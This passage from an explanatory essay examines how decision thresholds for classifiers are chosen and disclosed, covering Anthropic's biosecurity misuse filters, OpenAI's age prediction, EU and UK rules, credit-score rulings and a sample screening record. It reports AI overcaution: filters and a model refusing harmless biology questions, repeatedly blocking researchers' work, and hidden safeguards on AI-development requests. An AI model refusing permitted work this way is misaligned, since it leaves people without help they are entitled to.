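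If the calculation includes a large enough catastrophe, such as a pandemic that kills millions, almost any number of refusals looks worthwhile, and the best policy may be to block the whole subject, as Anthropic nearly did. The main limit on this reasoning is that refusals can do serious harm too. Anthropic itself believes that AI's greatest opportunity to benefit the world is in biology and medicine. If a filter delays a new treatment, patients may die, and the calculation should count them as much as the victims of an attack.

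What people can get elsewhere also limits the effect of a refusal. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a researcher's test of six AI models on a question about a technique for preparing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5 and four models that anyone can download answered. An expert rated two of the downloadable models above Opus 5. The refusal therefore did the researcher little harm, but it probably protected nobody either. Refusals would matter more for the most dangerous questions if, as Anthropic's tests suggest, Fable 5 could give an attacker help that isn't available anywhere else.

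### Biologists, security staff and exemptions

The total number of wasted minutes doesn't show who loses them. If all 500 refusals fall on the 1% of requests that concern biology or security, the filter blocks 5% of those requests. A biologist who sends 20 such requests a day will be refused about once a day, while the average user who sends 20 requests a day will be refused once every 100 days. Small harms that repeatedly fall on the same people can make a tool useless for their work. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research. The company also charges for some blocked requests, so a biologist may have to pay for a refusal. It says that charging for them disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

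These users can make much the same complaint as the rodeo spectator whom a court holds liable on attendance figures alone. The filter stops them because of the subject they work on, though most people who work on it are harmless. One answer is to collect evidence about the person. Anthropic does this through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Claude models with looser biology filters, and its Cyber Verification Program, which does something similar for security teams. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can also use the Mythos models, Anthropic's most capable for biology and cybersecurity.

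Exemptions let a company keep a low threshold for users it hasn't verified without blocking every expert. But they arrived after the filters, and Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in a programme, set up with the US government, that lets life scientists use Mythos models. Exemptions are also likely to favour people at established institutions over students and independent researchers, who find it harder to prove who they are.

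Vetting can also fail by approving people who pose a risk. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Being a real scientist is therefore weak evidence of being harmless, at least among the few people whose requests look most alarming. The cases also support Anthropic's claim that dangerous work can look like ordinary research.

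### What the two companies disclose

| | OpenAI's age prediction | Anthropic's misuse filters |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Under 18" when unsure, with no number | A "safety margin", with no number |
| Reason | Protecting teenagers from harmful content | Misuse could be catastrophic |
| False positives | No rate in the launch post or help page | Some rates, and changes since launch |
| Notice | Email and prompt when a new prediction moves an account to teen mode | Message in the conversation when the model switches |
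| Remedy | Selfie or ID | Feedback, or an application for vetted access |

Anthropic explains its trade-off more fully than OpenAI does. It says which harmless requests it expects to block and why it released the model anyway, while OpenAI mostly describes the protections and leaves readers to work out the drawbacks for adults. Neither company says in its explanation how many wrongly restricted users would be too many.

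Anthropic hasn't always told users when a filter acted. At launch, Fable 5 had hidden safeguards against some requests about developing advanced AI, a category unrelated to weapons. After researchers objected, the company made them visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters, but users can at least report the false positives they see.

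OpenAI offers the better remedy for an individual, mainly because age can be proved with a document. A 30-year-old mistaken for a minor can show a passport, and the restrictions end. Anthropic has to judge each application because no document proves that a virologist means no harm. A user who only sends feedback may help improve the next version of the filter without getting their own question answered.

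## Ways to document, approve and review a classifier's threshold

Courts and breast screening programmes have developed six practices that let outsiders check a threshold and argue about it.

| Practice | Example |
|---|---|
| A public body sets the standard in advance | The law fixes the criminal standard of proof before a trial starts |
| It gives reasons | In *Addington*, the US Supreme Court explained why committing someone to hospital takes stronger evidence than a dispute over money |
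| It publishes error rates against a target range | NHS screening units' recall rates appear beside "acceptable" and "achievable" levels |
| Someone traces and reviews known errors | NHS reviewers re-examine the old mammograms of women with interval cancers |
| Individuals can appeal | A convicted person can argue that the judge misstated the standard |
| The public body records and justifies changes | The UK Supreme Court published its reasons for confirming a lower standard for suicide findings |

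Neither institution follows all six. Courts don't publish error rates, and a woman who thinks the NHS recalls too few people can't appeal against its standards. AI rules also cover only part of the list.

### Who chooses the threshold, and why

The broadest of these rules is the European Union's AI Act, which places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the duties on accuracy apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

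Article 15 will require high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", but it gives no figure and doesn't say how to weigh a false positive against a miss. The European Commission has to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which should help buyers compare products. But two companies could measure their errors in the same way and still choose different thresholds. In the 10,000-case example, one could choose threshold A and the other threshold B, and each could call its accuracy appropriate.

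A single legal threshold for all high-risk systems would be worse, because it would repeat the fault Kaplow found in civil courts, which apply a 50% threshold to every case. Breast screening is a better model, since a public body sets limits for one service whose errors it understands. Article 15 doesn't require anyone to set such limits for hiring software.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers voluntarily publish a page or two about each model, including what decision thresholds it uses and why they chose them. Ideally, an online card would have a slider that lets readers move the threshold and see how the error rates change. Developers should also state on the card which errors they tried hardest to avoid. For example, people who run a surveillance system may worry most about misses, and the people it watches about false positives.

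Their own sample cards show how easily the reasons for a threshold can be left out. One describes a program that detects smiles in photos. It reports results at a threshold of 0.5, where four kinds of error rate all fall between 4% and 14%, but gives no reason why the rates should be similar. The other, for a classifier of toxic comments, uses a performance measure that doesn't depend on any threshold, which leaves the choice to whoever uses the classifier.

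A model card template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still lists thresholds "and their rationale" as information to provide. Mitchell and colleagues admit that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and they recommend outside audits as well.

British government departments have to publish something similar. Under the UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), a public body describes each tool, gives the job title of the senior person accountable for it, lists the alternatives it considered and explains how people can appeal. According to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), the requirement covers central government tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect the public. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory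 across government* (2025) reports that the government had published more than 50 records by May 2025.

The UK standard clearly identifies who is responsible, but its guidance on performance lets each team choose its own metrics and doesn't require a decision threshold. In a fictional example in the guidance, a council uses software to allocate school places and will reconfigure its model if a measure of equal treatment by sex or religion falls to 0.85 or below. The example sets the limit in advance and states what happens if it is reached, but doesn't explain why the limit is 0.85.

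### Error rates without a target range

Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required online platforms to report on their content moderation at least once a year. The European Commission's *DSA brings transparency* says the reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation.

Early reports were hard to compare because companies presented their figures differently. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025) announced a common template, and the first reports to use it were due in late February 2026. The largest platforms must report twice a year, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

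One of these reports is Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), the Danish-language page for the EU report the company published on 27 February. The full report is a spreadsheet with separate sheets for removals, appeals, staff and automated moderation. Other companies fill in the same template, so a researcher can compare their sheets on automated moderation with Snap's.

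The reporting duty doesn't include a target range, so a company can publish a high error rate and still comply. A single error rate can also mislead when violations are rare. In the 10,000-case example, flagging nobody produced the fewest errors. The NHS avoids this problem by setting separate limits for recalls and interval cancers.

The AI Act also requires companies to state the accuracy of high-risk systems, but in instructions written for the organisations that use them. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must include the accuracy metrics and, "when appropriate", results for particular groups of people. Article 13 doesn't mention decision thresholds. A company may explain its choice of threshold in the technical documentation it keeps for regulators, but a rejected job applicant is unlikely to see that documentation or the instructions.

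### Finding the cases a system missed

The instructions must also explain, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs. The Act has a separate chapter on monitoring products after sale. Logs help investigate false positives because the person affected may complain, and someone can then look up the case. They help less with misses, which seldom lead to complaints and appear in the log only as cases with low scores.

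The NHS finds its misses by matching screening records with cancer records. An organisation without such records can check a sample of the cases it left alone, though it has to choose the sample carefully. At threshold B, the classifier leaves 9,831 cases alone, of which 30 are misses. Checking 416 of them at random would find about one miss, while checking the 416 that scored between thresholds A and B would find 20. The other ten scored below threshold A, so finding them would take a much larger sample or outside evidence.

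Neither the AI Act's articles on accuracy and instructions nor the DSA's reporting duty requires a sample like this. The fictional council in the UK guidance counts successful appeals and decisions that staff overrule. Those counts are useful but include only errors somebody has already noticed.

### Two rulings on credit scores

European law does more for people who want to appeal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in principle prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. It allows them when a contract requires them, when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. The person affected can then ask for a human to step in and can contest the result.

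In its SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), considered who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused on grounds of trade secrecy to reveal what went into the score or how much each item counted. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

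The CJEU held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks turn down almost everyone whose score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain it properly, because SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

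The same gap in responsibility can arise whenever one organisation applies a threshold to another's scores. A vendor can say that the customer chose the cut-off, while the customer says it followed the vendor's default. The SCHUFA ruling closes the gap only where users nearly always follow the score. Under that ruling, a tool that people often overrule, as Utah judges did with the PSA, might not count as making a decision.

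In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on what a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too poor. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that a woman scored by a company should receive the formula, the data about her, the value she got for each factor and the ranges within which different data counted the same. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores that the company had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

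The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, but that a complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't be clear enough. It suggested that the company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

An explanation like that would show an applicant how close she came to the cut-off, for example that the company would have accepted her with €200 more income a month. It wouldn't tell her how many reliable customers the cut-off turns away or why the company finds that number acceptable. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says the explanation must let people understand and challenge the decision. The applicant could use this one to correct her data, but it would hardly help her argue that the threshold is too strict.

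The AI Act contains a similar right, which also covers decisions that people make using a high-risk system's output. It entitles people significantly harmed by such a decision to learn what part the system played and the main elements of the decision (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). A commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that this right may have limited practical effect, because the GDPR already has an equivalent and the new one applies only to high-risk systems. BEUC, a consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge AI decisions effectively.

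Under the DSA, platforms can't use software alone to decide complaints. For users in the EU, this prohibits what happened to the Al-Shifa video, when Meta's classifiers both removed the post and rejected the appeal. It is less clear how well the ban works in practice. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a European Parliament written question, asks the Commission how it enforces the ban.

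All these rights mainly help people a system has acted against. Someone harmed by a miss, such as the next victim of a fraudster the filter didn't catch, usually has no decision to appeal.

### Recording changes

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to list in its instructions any changes it had planned when the system was first assessed. The list resembles the change control plans that the US Food and Drug Administration approves for medical devices. But if a hospital or an employer moves the threshold within the range the provider allows, Article 13 doesn't require it to record the new setting or the reason.

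British police chiefs made that kind of change in 2024, when they reversed an increase in their facial recognition threshold. The UK recording standard might not have revealed the change. According to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is only recommended outside central government, so police forces don't have to follow it. Its guidance also lets public bodies withhold information that could harm law enforcement.

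Mitchell and colleagues' card for the toxic comment classifier is a better example. It shows results for two versions side by side, so readers can see that the first performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". An organisation that changes a threshold could likewise publish the error rates at the old and new settings on the same set of cases.

### A sample threshold record

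The record below applies all six practices to the 10,000-case example. It is for an imaginary eye screening service that uses a classifier to decide which patients to call back for a specialist examination.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | From 1 January 2027, call back every patient who scores at or above threshold A |
| Who decided | The service's board, by six votes to two, after consulting patients |
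| Option A, per 10,000 patients | 90 cases found, 10 missed, 495 unnecessary examinations |
| Option B, per 10,000 patients | 70 cases found, 30 missed, 99 unnecessary examinations |
| Implied trade-off of choosing A | About 20 extra unnecessary examinations for each extra case found (plausible range 13 to 32) |
| Reason | A late diagnosis can cost a patient their sight, while an examination takes an hour. The board would accept up to 25 unnecessary examinations to find one more case. |
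| Dissent | Two members preferred B because A would lengthen the wait for patients who are already ill |
| Checks for misses | Each year, examine 400 patients who scored just below A, and match all patients with hospital records |
| Appeals | Any patient who was not called back can ask for an examination |
| Review date | 1 December 2027 |
| Triggers for an earlier review | New cameras or software; a recall rate below 5% or above 7%; disease found in fewer than 13% of the patients called back |

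The 13% trigger comes from the board's limit of 25 unnecessary examinations for each extra case found. If the share of patients with the disease fell to 0.8%, choosing A over B would roughly reach that limit, and the specialists would find the disease in about 13% of those called back. Within weeks, the service can calculate the percentage of called-back patients who have the disease, long before it learns how many cases it missed.

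The record also needs results by group:

| | Under 60 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Cases found at A | 25 of 30 | 65 of 70 |
| Cases found at B | 18 of 30 | 52 of 70 |
| Unnecessary examinations at A | 240 | 255 |
| Unnecessary examinations at B | 42 | 57 |
| Extra unnecessary examinations per extra case found | 28 | 15 |

A's average is 20, but it exceeds the board's limit for younger patients. The board could use B for patients under 60 and A for everyone else. But the figure of 28 depends on only seven extra cases, so the board could also reasonably keep one threshold and review it when there is more data. Either way, the board should record its reason.

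The UK guidance says most teams complete a record like this in three to five hours once they have the information. Most of the work comes before that, in testing the classifier at more than one threshold and on each group.

### Objections to publishing the threshold

Publishing a threshold could help people evade it. The UK guidance warns that someone might change their behaviour to avoid triggering a fraud alert. How much this matters depends on what they change. If an insurer reveals that it investigates every claim above £5,000, dishonest customers will submit false claims for £4,900 instead. But applicants who learn that a lender gives missed payments heavy weight may start paying their bills on time, which makes them better borrowers.

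The sample record would give very little help to someone trying to cheat, because nobody can work out their own score from the number of unnecessary examinations. Where people can calculate their scores, an organisation could publish the error rates and give the exact cut-off only to a regulator. The UK guidance similarly recommends a record with some fields blanked out, and a brief explanation, over no record at all.

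Companies also cite trade secrecy, as SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet did. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU ruled that a company must show the information it claims is secret to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled against an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever access would reveal a trade secret.

This compromise is fair but slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and the CJEU ruled more than five years later. Routinely publishing error rates would avoid many of these disputes, since the rates reveal little about how a model works.

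Another objection is that the numbers look more exact than they are. In the sample record, the figure of 20 examinations per extra case comes from only 20 extra cases, and the board's limit of 25 falls within the plausible range of 13 to 32. The data therefore can't prove that A meets the limit, but they do show that A would be wrong for a board that would accept only ten examinations per extra case and right for one that would accept 50. Omitting the figure would hide how little data the board had without making the decision more certain.

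Even if choosing a threshold is a value judgment, a public survey can't settle it, because, as with breast screening, a majority can't accept the errors on everyone else's behalf. Group discussion is one alternative. *Value Cards* (2020) describes a teaching kit in which students compare eight models with accuracies from 43% to 71%. Each card shows a model's error rates overall and for different groups, so that students can discuss the trade-offs.

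In a discussion, unlike a survey, people can change their minds after hearing from those who would bear the errors. But a small group may not represent everyone affected, and its most confident members may dominate. Surveys and discussions are both better used as evidence of how bad people think each error is than as a way to set the threshold. A named body still has to make that decision and answer for it.

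### When many organisations use the same classifier

One organisation's threshold record can't show what happens when many others use the same classifier. Suppose a hiring program rejects a good applicant because of an accidental pattern in its training data, such as a college that a few bad employees happened to attend. In 2022, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argued that if only one employer uses the program, the program's arbitrariness alone doesn't wrong her, because employers have no general duty to choose staff efficiently. But if most employers use it, she may be unable to find work. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, and that a pattern that doesn't help the employers can't justify it.

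Sharing a classifier can greatly increase the chance that every employer rejects the same good applicant. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant has about a one in ten million chance of being rejected by all ten, but if they share one classifier and one threshold, the chance is one in five. Each employer's own error rate is 20% in both cases, so no employer could detect the difference from its own records.

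Competition between vendors may not solve the problem, because programs trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Similarly, if banks nearly always follow the same agency's credit score, an error in that score can affect an applicant at one bank after another.

This weakens the comparison with juries. A court chooses new jurors for each trial, so one jury's odd theory about what liars look like affects only one defendant. A job seeker may face the same classifier with every job application. Jurors can share prejudices, though, so a defendant from an unpopular group may face the same bias from any jury. Still, a classifier with the same error rates as a jury can do more harm to the people it misjudges.

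Wrongly rejecting an applicant does more harm if nobody else will hire them, so under the expected-cost rule, employers who share a classifier should require stronger evidence before rejecting someone. No single employer has much reason to consider this added harm, which is an argument for having a public body set the limit. At the least, a threshold record should include the number of other organisations that use the same scores.

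Developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Creel and Hellman propose picking one of these models at random for each application, so that a good applicant whom one model would always reject gets a chance elsewhere. Employers would lose little or nothing.

If chance plays a part in hiring decisions, two identical applicants could get different answers on the same day, and the company would have to explain why. People generally regard it as a fault in the legal system when two juries reach different verdicts on the same evidence. In hiring, the inconsistency seems acceptable because it avoids shutting the same people out of every job, provided that the models really are equally good.

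Setting a different threshold at each employer would help less. It might let an applicant who falls just short of one threshold pass another, but someone the shared classifier scores far too low will still fail them all.
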